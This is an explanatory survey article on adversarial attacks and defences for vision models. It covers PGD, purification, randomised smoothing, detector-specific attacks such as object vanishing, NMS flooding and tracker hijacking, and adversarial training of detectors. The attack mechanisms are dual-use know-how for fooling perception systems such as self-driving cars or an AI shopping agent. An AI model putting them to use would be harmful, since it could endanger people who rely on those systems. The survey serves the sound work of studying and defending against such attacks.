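# Why defences built for image classifiers often fail to carry over to video, object detection and pose estimation

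## What classifier defences do and what the three tasks require

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly and deliberately to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. The best-known cases involve image classifiers, models that take one picture and return one label. *Visual adversarial attacks and defenses*, a Queen Mary University of London web page drawn from a 2021 book chapter, illustrates how a faint change to a photograph of a hare leads a classifier to label it an armadillo. According to NIST (2025), the US standards agency, two research groups independently found an effective way to build such inputs in 2013. Researchers have since proposed many defences, most of them for image classifiers.

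Much of computer vision does something else. A video classifier reads many frames before it gives a label. An object detector returns a set of labelled boxes, and a pose estimator returns the coordinates of elbows, knees and other keypoints. A defence transfers if it keeps its protection when someone moves it from image classifiers to one of these tasks. (The literature also uses "transfer" for an attack that works on several models. That is attack transferability, a separate matter.)

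### How an attack works

The attacker's problem fits on one line:

max over δ of L(f(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the image, y the correct answer, f the model and δ the change to the image. L is the loss, which grows as the model's answer gets worse. The perturbation budget ε caps the size of δ, as measured by the norm ‖·‖. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so a budget of 8/255 lets every pixel value change by up to 8 on the usual 0 to 255 scale. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) notes that an ℓ2 budget of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255, or a thousand pixels by 8 each.

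The standard way to search for δ is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as the usual test. It starts from a random point within the budget and repeats three steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which shows for each pixel whether raising or lowering it would make the model's answer worse.
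2. Move the input a small step in that direction. Under ℓ∞, every pixel moves by the same amount, up or down.
3. If the total change now exceeds the budget, project it back to the nearest point inside. Under ℓ∞ this means clipping each pixel.

Mądry and colleagues treated PGD as about the strongest attack that gradients alone allow, mainly because the final losses clustered tightly when they restarted it from 100,000 random points around the same image. AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks, usually finds more adversarial examples, so PGD is a little weaker than they concluded. In the supplement to *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), one ImageNet classifier keeps 48.4% accuracy under PGD and 42.4% under AutoAttack, with the same budget of 4/255.

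### The families of defence

Adversarial training changes the model. At each training step, the developer attacks the current batch of images, usually with PGD, and trains the model to label the attacked images correctly. In the formula above, this places the attacker's maximisation over δ inside a minimisation over the model's parameters.

Purification leaves the model unchanged and tries to remove the attack from the input before the model processes it. JPEG compression and blurring are versions that take little compute. Diffusion purifiers add random noise to the image and then remove it with a generative model. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) explains that too much noise erases the content and too little leaves the attack in place. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced DiffPure, the best-known diffusion purifier, and states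 that it is too slow for real-time use.

Randomised smoothing replaces the model's answer with a vote. The defender classifies many copies of the image, each with fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and returns the most frequent label. The vote comes with a certificate, a proof that no change within a stated budget can alter the result. Cohen and colleagues proved that the label holds for every δ with an ℓ2 norm below

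R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where p_A is the probability of the winning label, p_B that of the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is about 0.64. In practice the defender estimates the probabilities from samples, so the guarantee holds with a chosen high level of confidence.

Lipschitz limits can also provide a certificate. A model has Lipschitz constant K if its output never moves more than K times as far as its input. If K is small and the top label leads by a wide margin, an input change of size ε cannot change the prediction. However, Cohen and colleagues point out that known bounds on K for a whole network tend to be very loose for expressive networks.

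Patch defences address attacks that change one small region of the image by any amount, for instance with a printed sticker. These attacks are limited by the area of the patch instead of by ε. Some defences try to find the patch and cover it, and others limit how much any one region can affect the output. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) lists patches, stickers and printed clothing among the physical attacks on object detectors.

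Attack detection, which is unrelated to object detection, is meant only to flag inputs that look manipulated. NIST cites research showing that this is as hard as building a defence.

Even on image classifiers the protection is partial, so a defence that transferred perfectly to another task would still have limits. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compiled results for 186 adversarially trained models. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes, the models keep an average of 53% accuracy under AutoAttack at ℓ∞ 8/255, and the best keeps 75%. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, the average is 47% at ℓ∞ 4/255, and the models score 8.5 points lower on clean images than ordinary models of the same architectures.

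### What counts as a test

Attacks differ in what the attacker knows. *VideoPure* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a black-box attacker, who knows neither the model nor the defence, from a gray-box attacker, who knows the model but not the defence. An adaptive attacker knows both. NIST applies "gray-box" to many kinds of partial knowledge, but the narrower sense is more useful for judging defences because it isolates the effect of keeping the defence secret.

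That effect can account for most of a defence's benefit. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, tested purifiers in front of an AI agent that picks products from images of shop pages. With JPEG compression, the agent kept 40.0% accuracy against a gray-box attacker and 8.3% against an adaptive one. With a diffusion purifier on the same pages, accuracy fell from 87.5% to 57.5%. JPEG lost about four fifths of its gray-box score and the diffusion purifier about a third. The loss varies too much between defences to estimate adaptive accuracy from a gray-box result, so evaluators have to run the adaptive attack.

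If P is the purifier, the attacker can treat f(P(x)) as a single model and run PGD on it, but the gradients often fail. JPEG rounds numbers off, which leaves no usable gradient, and a randomised defence gives a different gradient on each run. This causes gradient masking, where the model looks robust because the attacker's gradients are uninformative, even though inputs that fool it still exist within the budget. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on this effect. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. Two of the tools they used are now routine. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) runs the real defence forwards but substitutes a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, and expectation over transformation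 (EOT) averages the gradient over many random draws.

Athalye and colleagues also listed warning signs of masking, such as a single-step attack beating a repeated one, or a larger budget failing to make the attack more successful. Researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as proof of real robustness. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) showed that this was a mistake, because some masked defences have none of the signs.

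A defence that survives an adaptive attack may still fail against a better-designed one. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen published defences, nearly all of which had survived adaptive tests by their own designers. Those tests often reused an attack built for an earlier defence. Diffusion purifiers are a current example. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), the approximation usually used in BPDA assumes that the purifier barely changes the image, which is roughly true of JPEG and blurring but a poor fit for diffusion. In *TARO* (2026), two standard diffusion purifiers drop to 0.0% accuracy under an attack designed for them, though that attack works outside the usual norm budgets. A defence moved to a new task calls for the same caution, because an attack tuned to break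 it on a classifier may be badly tuned for a detector.

### Three tasks and their scores

Of the three tasks, video classification is the most similar to image classification. The input is a stack of N frames, each with height, width and colour channels, and the output is one label, such as "playing tennis". The metric is accuracy, the share of clips labelled correctly. The attacker's formula still applies, but δ now covers every frame, and the attacker may perturb all of them or only a few.

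An object detector takes a single image and returns a list of unknown length, in which each entry has a box, a class and a confidence value. Evaluators judge a box's position by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Shifting a 100-pixel square box 20 pixels sideways reduces its IoU with the original to 0.67. A 34-pixel shift reduces it to just under 0.5, the most lenient threshold in common use.

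Detectors are usually scored by mean average precision, or mAP. A prediction counts as correct if its class is right and its IoU clears the threshold, and each true object can count only once. The evaluator goes through the predictions from most to least confident, tracking precision (the share of predictions so far that are correct) against recall (the share of true objects found so far). Average precision is the area under that curve, and mAP is its mean over classes. The COCO benchmark, a large collection of everyday scenes, also averages over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. mAP can therefore fall because boxes disappear, shift, change class or appear where there is no object, whereas a classifier can only err by choosing the wrong class.

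Pose estimators return a fixed set of points for each person, 17 in COCO's scheme. The simpler score is the percentage of correct keypoints (PCK), the share that land within a set distance of the true position. Papers base that distance on different reference lengths, and two PCK figures are comparable only if the reference length is the same. *FISICA* (2026) uses a fraction of the diagonal of the person's box, while *Transformers with Joint Tokens and Local-Global Attention for Efficient Human Pose Estimation* (2025) uses a variant called PCKh, which allows half the length of the head. If a person is 100 pixels wide and 200 tall with a 30-pixel head, a wrist placed 18 pixels off passes at a tenth of the diagonal (22 pixels) but fails under PCKh (15 pixels).

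Object keypoint similarity (OKS) gives partial credit:

OKS = Σᵢ exp(−dᵢ² / (2s²kᵢ²)) / n

The sum runs over the n keypoints that have a labelled position. The error at keypoint i is dᵢ, s is the size of the person in the image, and kᵢ is a tolerance for that type of keypoint, since annotators can place an eye more precisely than a hip. A keypoint scores 0.61 if its error equals s·kᵢ and 0.14 if its error is twice as large. OKS serves the same purpose for poses as IoU does for boxes. *Benchmarking and Error Diagnosis in Multi-Instance Pose Estimation* (2017) describes how COCO computes average precision for poses, modelled on the detection score.

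### Where a defence can break

A video classifier takes a clip instead of a single image, but it still outputs class labels and scores. Defences for image classifiers will therefore usually run on video, since they can still take a vote over labels or measure the margin between the top two scores. However, adversarial training needs more computation because it has to attack whole clips at every step. Purifiers that clean each frame separately also ignore the links between frames, which Jiang and colleagues found weakens the defence.

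Detection and pose estimation take a single image, as classification does, but return a different form of output. A purifier therefore runs unchanged, while defences that depend on the form of the output need to be reconsidered. Adversarial training needs a new loss to maximise. Randomised smoothing can no longer take a majority vote, because two noisy copies of a street scene will rarely produce identical sets of boxes. Purification can also remove fine detail. Lin and colleagues found that shrinking photographs to 256 × 256 pixels, as one purifier's official pipeline does, lowered their agent's score on questions about text in the picture by 35.7 points, even with no attack. Purifying at full resolution lowered it by 4.0 points. Small objects and wrists are plausibly as fragile as small print, though the experiment did not include them.

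"Does not transfer" can therefore describe four different situations:

- The method cannot be applied as written, because one of its steps has no meaning for the new output. Majority voting over sets of boxes is an example.
- It applies but protects less. The fair measure is how much of its own clean score the model keeps under a comparable adaptive attack, since 50% accuracy and an mAP of 50 are different quantities.
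- It works after redesign. Someone replaces the part that failed and the new version protects, which is evidence for the new version only.
- Nobody has tested it, and the answer could go either way.

Many combinations of defence and task are untested. Of the 24 defences in the table from Queen Mary University of London, 20 are for image classification, one is for object detection, and none is for video classification or pose estimation. The table is a selection from several years ago, but later surveys have also been uneven in coverage. Chattopadhyay and colleagues compared their survey with ten earlier ones, published between 2018 and 2023, and only one of the ten covered object detection.

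## How boxes, keypoints and time give an attacker more ways to succeed

A detector can go wrong in more ways than a classifier, so an attacker can choose which error to cause, or slow the system down instead. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) classifies attacks partly by outcome, which depends largely on the step of the detector that the attacker interferes with.

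### From image to boxes

A detector starts with a backbone, the part of the network that extracts features, which developers often pretrain as an image classifier. It then generates candidate boxes, often thousands per image. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first propose regions that may contain an object, then classify and refine them. One-stage detectors such as the YOLO family predict boxes and labels in a single pass. DETR-family detectors use transformers and output a fixed number of boxes directly.

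For each candidate, the model predicts four numbers that describe the box, a probability for each class and, in many designs, an objectness score, which is the probability that the box contains any object at all. During training, a separate loss measures the error in each. Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, give typical forms:

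- Classification loss: −Σᵢ Σ꜀ yᵢ꜀ log pᵢ꜀. Here yᵢ꜀ is 1 if candidate i belongs to class c and 0 otherwise, and pᵢ꜀ is the predicted probability.
- Localisation loss: Σᵢ Σⱼ s(bᵢⱼ − b̂ᵢⱼ), where b is the true box, b̂ the predicted one, and j runs over the centre coordinates, width and height. The function s(z) is z²/2 for errors smaller than 1 and |z| − 1/2 for larger ones, which stops a few badly misplaced boxes from dominating.
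- Objectness loss: −Σᵢ [oᵢ log ôᵢ + (1 − oᵢ) log(1 − ôᵢ)], where oᵢ is 1 if candidate i contains an object and ôᵢ is the predicted probability that it does.

The classification and localisation sums cover only candidates matched to a real object, while the objectness sum covers every candidate, including the empty ones. The loss L in the attacker's formula is a weighted sum of these terms, so the attacker can raise the whole sum or target a single term.

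The detector then filters the candidates. It drops those whose confidence is below a threshold and removes duplicates by non-maximum suppression (NMS):

1. Keep the most confident box that remains.
2. Delete every other box whose IoU with it exceeds a set limit.
3. Repeat until there are no boxes left to process.

DETR and similar models do without NMS, because their training matches each real object to a single prediction.

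### What an attack on each step does

An attacker can make an object vanish by lowering the objectness of every candidate that covers it below the threshold, without raising the score of any other class. An ordinary classifier cannot fail this way because it always returns a label. DETR has no separate objectness score, but its background class serves the same purpose. *Give Me Your Attention*, a 2022 paper on attacks against attention layers, used an adversarial patch to push DETR's predictions towards that class, and mAP fell to as low as 2.07. The evaluation excluded boxes that the patch mostly covered, so the patch was suppressing objects elsewhere in the picture.

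Raising objectness instead makes the detector report many objects that do not exist. An attacker can also cause this unintentionally. In an example from *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), a benchmark of segmentation and detection models, ordinary PGD made a DETR-type detector report objects that were not there. Blur and fog made the same detector misplace boxes and miss most of the real objects.

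Mislabelling is the attack most similar to an attack on a classifier. The attacker leaves the box in place and pushes the classification term towards another label, for one object or for all of them. Some attacks also exploit context, such as which objects usually appear together.

An attacker can also shift an object's box. ShiftAttack, one of the methods that Winter and colleagues review, raises the confidence of candidate boxes that fit the object poorly, so NMS keeps a poor box and deletes the good one as a duplicate. If the remaining box doesn't meet the IoU threshold, the evaluator counts both a false detection and a missed object.

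Other attacks stop NMS from deleting anything. Daedalus shrinks the predicted boxes until they no longer overlap, which leaves dense false detections. PhantomSponges adds so many non-existent objects that NMS takes longer to run. If no boxes overlap, NMS has to compare every pair, which means 4,950 comparisons for 100 boxes and about 50 million for 10,000. A purifier or a retrained model could restore every label and still leave a real-time system too slow to use.

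TOG, an attack suite from 2020, can produce most of these outcomes by using the gradients of the detector's loss and changing only the objective. Winter and colleagues ran it on a YOLOv3 model with a clean mAP of 78.7. The untargeted version reduced mAP to 1.9, the vanishing version to 17.2, the fabrication version to 37.1, and two mislabelling versions to 20.5 and 16.4.

An attacker can make a pose estimator misplace one wrist, swap left and right, or distort the whole skeleton. Many pose estimators also run a person detector first, so making the detector miss someone removes that person's skeleton entirely. How easily an attacker can move a keypoint depends partly on whether the model predicts heatmaps or coordinates.

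### What a single score hides

All the attacks on accuracy can lower mAP, but the size of the drop does not identify the cause. mAP falls to zero if an attack changes every label but leaves every box in place, and also if it makes every object disappear. Extra boxes may lower mAP a lot or not at all, because average precision depends on how detections are ranked by confidence, and false boxes ranked below all the true ones do not reduce it. mAP does not measure delay. *Weighted Average Precision* (Li and Velipasalar, 2020) also criticises mAP for giving boxes equal weight whatever their size, so a small, distant object can count as much as the car directly ahead.

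Another reason attack success rates are hard to compare is that each paper defines success differently. For the mislabelling attack EBAD, an image counts as a success if the detector gives the chosen object the target label with an IoU above 0.3. For ShiftAttack, the object must have no correct box but must have a misplaced one with the right label.

Winter and colleagues therefore added two metrics to mAP. APloc treats all classes as one, so it measures whether the detector finds objects, whatever it calls them. The classification success ratio, or CSR, is the share of real objects that have a well-placed box with the correct label:

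CSR = (number of objects found and correctly labelled) / (number of real objects)

For each object, the evaluation uses only the most confident box that overlaps it enough. An object that vanishes stays in the denominator of CSR and lowers it just as a wrong label does, so CSR is not independent of localisation failures, although the paper describes it that way. CSR and APloc are most informative together, because if CSR falls much further than APloc, the main problem is the labels.

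The benchmark covers seven detectors trained on COCO and tested on the VOC2007 test set, which has 20 object classes, at an IoU threshold of 0.5. It uses four attacks that alter the whole image. EBAD and CAA are both designed to cause wrong labels, and CAA does this using the context of the scene. OSFD distorts the model's internal features to cause any kind of error. PhantomSponges applies one fixed perturbation to every image to create extra boxes while keeping the real ones.

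Before the attacks, YOLOv3 had an mAP of 75.8, an APloc of 79.6 and a CSR of 85.8. The table gives the relative drop in each. CAA and EBAD used ε = 30 on the 0 to 255 scale. All four attacks had access to this model when they were built.

| Attack | Drop in mAP | Drop in APloc | Drop in CSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | 92.1% | 52.1% | 67.8% |
| EBAD, built on YOLOv3 | 74.5% | 19.5% | 51.0% |
| OSFD, built on YOLOv3 | 91.3% | 93.5% | 70.2% |
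| PhantomSponges | 16.0% | 10.1% | 11.4% |

The detector's mAP is almost the same under CAA and OSFD, but its APloc shows that it keeps about half of its ability to find objects under CAA and almost none under OSFD. OSFD leaves an APloc of 5.2 but a CSR of 25.6, which means that about a quarter of the objects still have a correctly labelled box. For APloc to be so low, false detections must be ranking above those boxes in confidence. A defence that only corrected labels would help against EBAD but do little against OSFD. Winter and colleagues found a similar gap when they trained detectors on one attack and tested them on another.

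The attacks in this comparison also have different budgets. In EBAD, ε limits the total change to a pixel value, while in CAA it limits each step of the attack. A total limit of 30/255 is almost four times the 8/255 that is standard for classifiers. When built on YOLOv3, OSFD changed no pixel value by more than 7, the smallest maximum in the benchmark, and still reduced APloc the most. However, its changes were more visible than those of EBAD at ε = 10 according to LPIPS, a measure designed to track human judgements of visual difference (0.19 against 0.11).

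### Weak attacks on DINO

Most of the attacks in the benchmark barely affected DINO, a later relative of DETR tested here with a large transformer backbone called Swin-L. It lost less than 5% of its mAP to CAA, EBAD and PhantomSponges. OSFD reduced its mAP by 15.4% when built on Faster R-CNN, 27.3% when built on YOLOv3 and 40.2% when built on a Mask R-CNN detector. Winter and colleagues give 27.3% as the maximum in their text, but their results include the 40.2% figure. The Mask R-CNN detector has a smaller backbone from the same Swin family, which may be why the attack carried over better.

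According to the benchmark, current attacks do not transfer well to modern transformer detectors. But transformer architecture alone does not explain the result. DETR with a convolutional backbone lost between 89.5% and 93.4% to OSFD, and Mask R-CNN with the small Swin backbone lost 77.6% and 85.5% to versions of OSFD built on other detectors. YOLOX, a newer convolutional detector, lost only about 11–12% to CAA and EBAD at ε = 30. DINO differs from the older models in size, backbone and training as well as architecture, and the benchmark does not separate their effects.

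The larger limitation is that DINO was tested only as a black-box target. Attackers built each perturbation on another detector and applied it to DINO without using DINO's gradients. Such a test can be misleading. The TOG attack that cut one YOLOv3's score from 78.7 to 1.9 cut the score of a second YOLOv3 implementation only from 75.8 to 59.5. The second model kept 78% of its score in that test, but less than 9% under OSFD perturbations built on that model itself.

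An attack can also fail because of a detail in image handling. AFOG, which targets transformer detectors, cut DETR's mAP to 13.2 in Winter and colleagues' tests. When they resized the attacked images to their original dimensions, mAP rose to 66.6. The perturbation was not built to withstand resizing, so the recovery is not evidence that resizing would stop an attacker who planned for it.

Direct attacks on detection transformers succeed. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers* (2024) found that attacks shrink the image regions that DETR's attention layers respond to, and concluded that attention does not protect the model sufficiently. *Corrupting Attention* (2026) attacks those layers directly and reduces DETR's mAP from 42.1 to 0.97 in ten steps, with a budget of about 8/255. AFOG reduces it to 4.1 with the same budget and number of steps. Both scores are close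 to zero, but the difference shows that the choice of objective matters even when the attacker has full access.

The detection half of *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* offers some white-box evidence on DINO itself. It scores 61 detectors by their worst mAP under PGD and a closely related attack, with a budget of 8/255 and 20 steps. DINO with a large backbone is among the few models that combine high clean accuracy with comparatively good scores under attack. But across all the detectors, the benchmark finds no correlation between clean accuracy and robustness, and transformer backbones have only a slight advantage. The attacks are generic ones from the classification literature, and the paper acknowledges that they may miss weaknesses specific to detectors. DINO may well be harder to attack than older models, but these results do not reliably measure how much harder.

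### One error can be enough

An image with ten objects gives an attacker ten targets. If each object independently survives an attack with probability 0.9, all ten survive with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. If each of a skeleton's 17 keypoints independently survives with probability 0.95, all 17 survive with probability 0.95¹⁷, or about 0.42. PCK would still be 95%, because it averages over keypoints.

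The independence assumption is probably a poor one, because one perturbation passes through one backbone and affects all the parts at once. If failures tend to occur in the same images, more images will have every part right, up to 90% for the ten objects and 95% for the skeletons. If failures are spread as widely as possible, the share could be as low as zero for the objects and 15% for the skeletons. Neither mAP nor PCK shows where a model falls within these ranges, so an evaluator who needs every part to be right has to count the images in which that happens.

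How much a missed detection matters depends on the use. A system that counts people in a crowd can tolerate one, but a car that misses a pedestrian may hit them. An attacker may also target only one object, and accuracy averaged over all objects can hide that failure.

### Attacks spread over frames

In video classification, the label is still the attacker's only target, but the attacker has many frames to work with. *Analysis and Extensions of Adversarial Training for Video Classification* (Kinfu and Vidal, 2022) describes several attacks that exploit the time dimension.

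Sparse attacks alter only a few frames. Let δₜ be the change to frame t. The attacker looks for a perturbation that fools the model while keeping this quantity small:

‖δ‖₂,₁ = Σₜ ‖δₜ‖₂

The norm adds up the Euclidean length of the change in each frame. Minimising this sum tends to push many terms to exactly zero, so the attack changes only a few frames. A related method ranks the frames by a saliency score and perturbs them one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring, until the label changes.

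Flickering attacks add the same colour offset to every pixel of a frame and a different offset to the next frame. For a clip of 16 colour frames of 224 × 224 pixels, the attacker chooses only 48 numbers, compared with about 2.4 million in an unrestricted attack. Penalty terms keep the offsets small and prevent abrupt changes between frames. Viewed alone, each frame would have only a faint tint. A purifier designed to remove fine-grained noise may have little to remove, because the pattern exists only across frames.

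Attackers can also restrict PGD to a patch or to the border of the frames. An ℓ∞ budget does not distinguish these cases, because it doesn't limit how many frames change or how the changes vary over time. Robustness to each kind of video attack therefore has to be tested separately.

### Trackers and errors that outlast the attack

A self-driving car needs to know where objects are going as well as where they are, so its software links detections from successive frames into tracks. The tracker often uses a Kalman filter, which stores an estimated position and velocity for each object. For every new frame, the tracker predicts where the object should be, matches the prediction to a detected box by their overlap (IoU), and uses that box to correct the estimate.

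To tolerate detector errors, the tracker starts a new track only after an object has appeared in a certain number of frames, and deletes a track only after the object has been missing for a longer period. In *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019) used recommended settings of 6 and 60 frames for video at 30 frames per second.

These rules defeat a simple vanishing attack. To remove an object from the tracker, the attacker has to hide it in 60 consecutive frames, since one successful detection can restart the count. Jia and colleagues estimated that this requires a success rate of over 98%, which no attack they knew of had reached. If the frames were independent, an attack with a per-frame success rate of 59 in 60 would hide the object for all 60 frames only about 36% of the time. A 90% chance would require a per-frame success rate of 99.8%.

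However, the stored velocity gives the attacker another option, which Jia and colleagues call tracker hijacking:

1. Erase the real box and create a false one of similar shape, shifted slightly to one side. The false box must be close enough for the tracker to match it to the existing track.
2. The tracker interprets the shift as movement and updates the object's velocity.
3. Stop the attack. The detector works normally again, but the track has drifted away and no longer matches the real object.

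The false track can last for 60 frames, or two seconds. The real object has to appear in six frames before it gets its own track, so it is missing for a fifth of a second. An attacker could make a parked car seem to pull out into the road, or make the car ahead seem to move out of the way.

Jia and colleagues tested this with YOLOv3 on 20 driving clips that they selected from a random sample of 100. On average the attack needed two to three consecutive frames. With three frames it succeeded almost every time, while an attack that only erased boxes succeeded in at most 25% of cases. One frame was enough in 30% or 50% of cases, depending on how much weight the filter gave to new detections. They altered recorded video digitally and used one type of tracker, so the rates may not hold for printed patches or current systems. The mechanism does not depend on YOLOv3, though, and any tracker that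 stores velocity gives an attacker a similar target.

Three frames are 1% of a ten-second clip. A defence could protect the detector in the other 99%, score well on average mAP and still let the tracker fail. Jia and colleagues recommend measuring track accuracy instead.

### Unsteady predictions without an attacker

Models can also fail from one frame to the next on ordinary video. In *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?* (2021), Shankar, Ramanan and colleagues measured this with models that are now old. They chose one frame from each of 3,139 videos and collected up to ten frames on either side, about a third of a second each way. Human reviewers removed any neighbouring frame that looked noticeably different. A model received credit for a set of frames only if it classified every remaining one correctly.

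This is close to how researchers score robustness to attacks, except that the worst case comes from real neighbouring frames instead of all images within a budget ε. The median drop in accuracy was 16 percentage points on one test set and 10 on the other. Detectors also did worse, with Faster R-CNN falling from 62.8 to 48.8 mAP. When Shankar and colleagues ignored the labels and scored only the boxes, it still fell from 76.6 to 64.2, so the boxes were unsteady too.

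Fine-tuning on video frames raised overall accuracy but left the gap on one test set almost unchanged, at 15.1 points. Training directly on the worst neighbouring frame reduced the gap to 6.4 points, but accuracy on the original frames fell from 80.8% to 36.2%. A classifier with strong ℓ∞ robustness did only about 3 points better than models of similar clean accuracy. Protection against small pixel changes therefore provided little of the stability that video requires. CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-text pairs, did much better without adversarial training, with its accuracy falling from 95.3% to 89.2%.

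## Adversarial training of object detectors and the role of a robust backbone

Adversarial training does not depend on the form of a model's output. It needs a loss and an attack that raises it, and a detector has a loss just as a classifier does. For a classifier with parameters θ, the developer solves

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

where E is the average over the training images. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is the training. For a detector, y becomes a list of labelled boxes and the loss becomes a sum:

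min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of (L_cls + L_loc + L_obj) ]

The three terms are the classification, localisation and objectness losses, though some detectors have no separate objectness term.

The outer problem is much the same as before, but the inner attack must now increase several losses with a single perturbation. Suppose that raising one pixel value by one level would increase the classification loss by 3 and reduce the localisation loss by 2. The sum goes up by 1, so PGD raises the pixel, which makes the label worse and the box better. PGD under ℓ∞ uses only the sign of the summed gradient, so wherever the gradients of two losses have opposite signs, the larger one determines the direction of the step. The resulting images may train the detector mostly against one kind of error.

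### Choosing between the losses

Zhang and Wang looked for this conflict between classification and localisation in SSD, an early one-stage detector, in *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection* (2019). Attacking either task's loss also damaged the other task, which they attribute partly to the shared backbone. But the gradients of the two losses differed in size and often in direction. When they attacked the same image many times from random starting points, the perturbations from the classification loss only partly overlapped with those from the localisation loss.

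Their training method therefore keeps the two attacks apart. For each training image, it does the following:

1. Start from a random point within the budget.
2. Take one attack step that raises only the classification loss, and separately one that raises only the localisation loss.
3. Compute the detector's total loss on both attacked images and keep the image with the higher total.
4. Update the detector on that image.

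With an attack budget of 8/255 on the VOC dataset, an ordinary SSD scored 72.1 mAP on clean images, 1.5 under an attack on classification and 0.0 under an attack on localisation. (VOC scores here use an IoU threshold of 0.5.) Zhang and Wang's adversarially trained version scored 48.0, 29.1 and 31.9 on the same three tests. Training on attacks against the summed loss, as in a direct copy of classifier training, gave 38.7, 18.3 and 27.2. Training on classification attacks alone gave 46.7, 21.8 and 32.2, and training on localisation attacks alone gave 51.9, 23.7 and 26.5.

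The method beat the direct copy on every measure. Both of its candidate images lie inside the budget, so an attack that solved the inner problem perfectly, by finding the image in the budget with the highest summed loss, would be at least as strong. The method's advantage must therefore come from how a single step approximates that maximum, or from how the resulting images affect training, and either could disappear under a different training set-up.

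The method lowered clean mAP on VOC by 24 points. On COCO, it lowered SSD's clean score from 39.8 to 27.8 but raised SSD's score under RAP, an attack on region proposals, from 2.8 to 16.5.

### Class weights, objectness and RobustDet

Later methods changed which errors the attack emphasises. In a picture of nine people and one dog, nine of the ten objects in the loss are people, so an attack on the total loss mostly targets people. Class-wise adversarial training, which Chen, Kung and Chen proposed in 2021, gives more weight to the loss from objects whose class is rarer in the image, such as the dog. *Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection* (2025), a survey, reports that class-wise training also ran about three times as fast as Zhang and Wang's method because it reuses gradients between updates.

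Neither recipe included a separate attack on objectness. The survey describes a modification by Choi and colleagues that generates a third candidate image from the objectness loss and keeps the most damaging of the three. They reported better robustness on driving scenes and on the traffic-related classes of COCO. Wang and colleagues trained on objectness attacks alone, to resist attacks that flood NMS with boxes and slow the detector down. Their protection depends on the hardware, because it relies on a hardware-dependent cap on the number of candidate boxes.

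Dong, Wei and Lin designed RobustDet (2022) to avoid the loss of clean accuracy. It adds a discriminator to SSD to detect whether an image is clean or attacked, and the detector uses different convolution filters for each case. A second component trains the network to extract similar features from both versions of an image. According to the survey, RobustDet lowered clean mAP by only about 2% on VOC and 5–6% on COCO. The original paper claimed a score of 41.5 under an attack on classification, about twice the other methods' scores in the tests below.

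### A stronger test of the early defences

Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, retested all three defences with a seemingly minor change to the attack's step size. Earlier evaluations had used either a single-step attack or PGD with a step as large as the whole budget. With a budget of 8, such a step can shift a pixel value by the full 8 levels at once. Li and colleagues took 20 steps of 2 levels each, because they had found that this step size did more damage than smaller or larger ones. They ran three attacks with full access to the detector, which targeted the classification loss, the localisation loss, and the class-weighted sum of the two, respectively.

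The table gives mAP on VOC for clean images and under the classification attack with a budget of 8/255. "Summed loss" copies classifier training directly. The last row adds the robust backbone that Li and colleagues propose.

| Training | SSD, clean | SSD, attacked | Faster R-CNN, clean | Faster R-CNN, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.2 | 1.3 | 80.4 | 0.1 |
| Zhang and Wang | 55.3 | 19.6 | 60.0 | 18.2 |
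| Class-wise | 54.2 | 21.0 | 58.2 | 19.1 |
| RobustDet | 75.4 | 0.7 | not tested | not tested |
| Summed loss | 54.8 | 20.7 | 58.5 | 19.0 |
| Summed loss, robust backbone | 58.2 | 25.2 | 69.7 | 32.2 |

RobustDet lost little accuracy on clean images, but it did worse under attack than the undefended detector when Li and colleagues tested it with its published code and weights. They kept the budget at 8 and changed only the step size. They concluded that the discriminator recognises large perturbations but misses a series of small updates. If the discriminator classifies an attacked image as clean, the detector applies its clean filters, which would explain why it is about as fragile as an ordinary SSD. The survey reports that Cheng and colleagues later found a related weakness, against attacks of only two or three steps, and built a detector that sorts images into clean, weakly attacked and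 strongly attacked. That design still depends on a component that recognises the attack.

The other two defences held up better. They keep about 20 points where an ordinary detector keeps almost none, so Li and colleagues' claim that earlier work gave "a false sense of security" is fair for RobustDet but too harsh for these two. Li and colleagues did not, however, reproduce the earlier advantage of choosing carefully between losses. On both detectors, the two methods performed about as well as training on the summed loss. Zhang and Wang had trained their models from scratch, while Li and colleagues started from detectors already trained on clean images, which may partly explain why the advantage disappeared.

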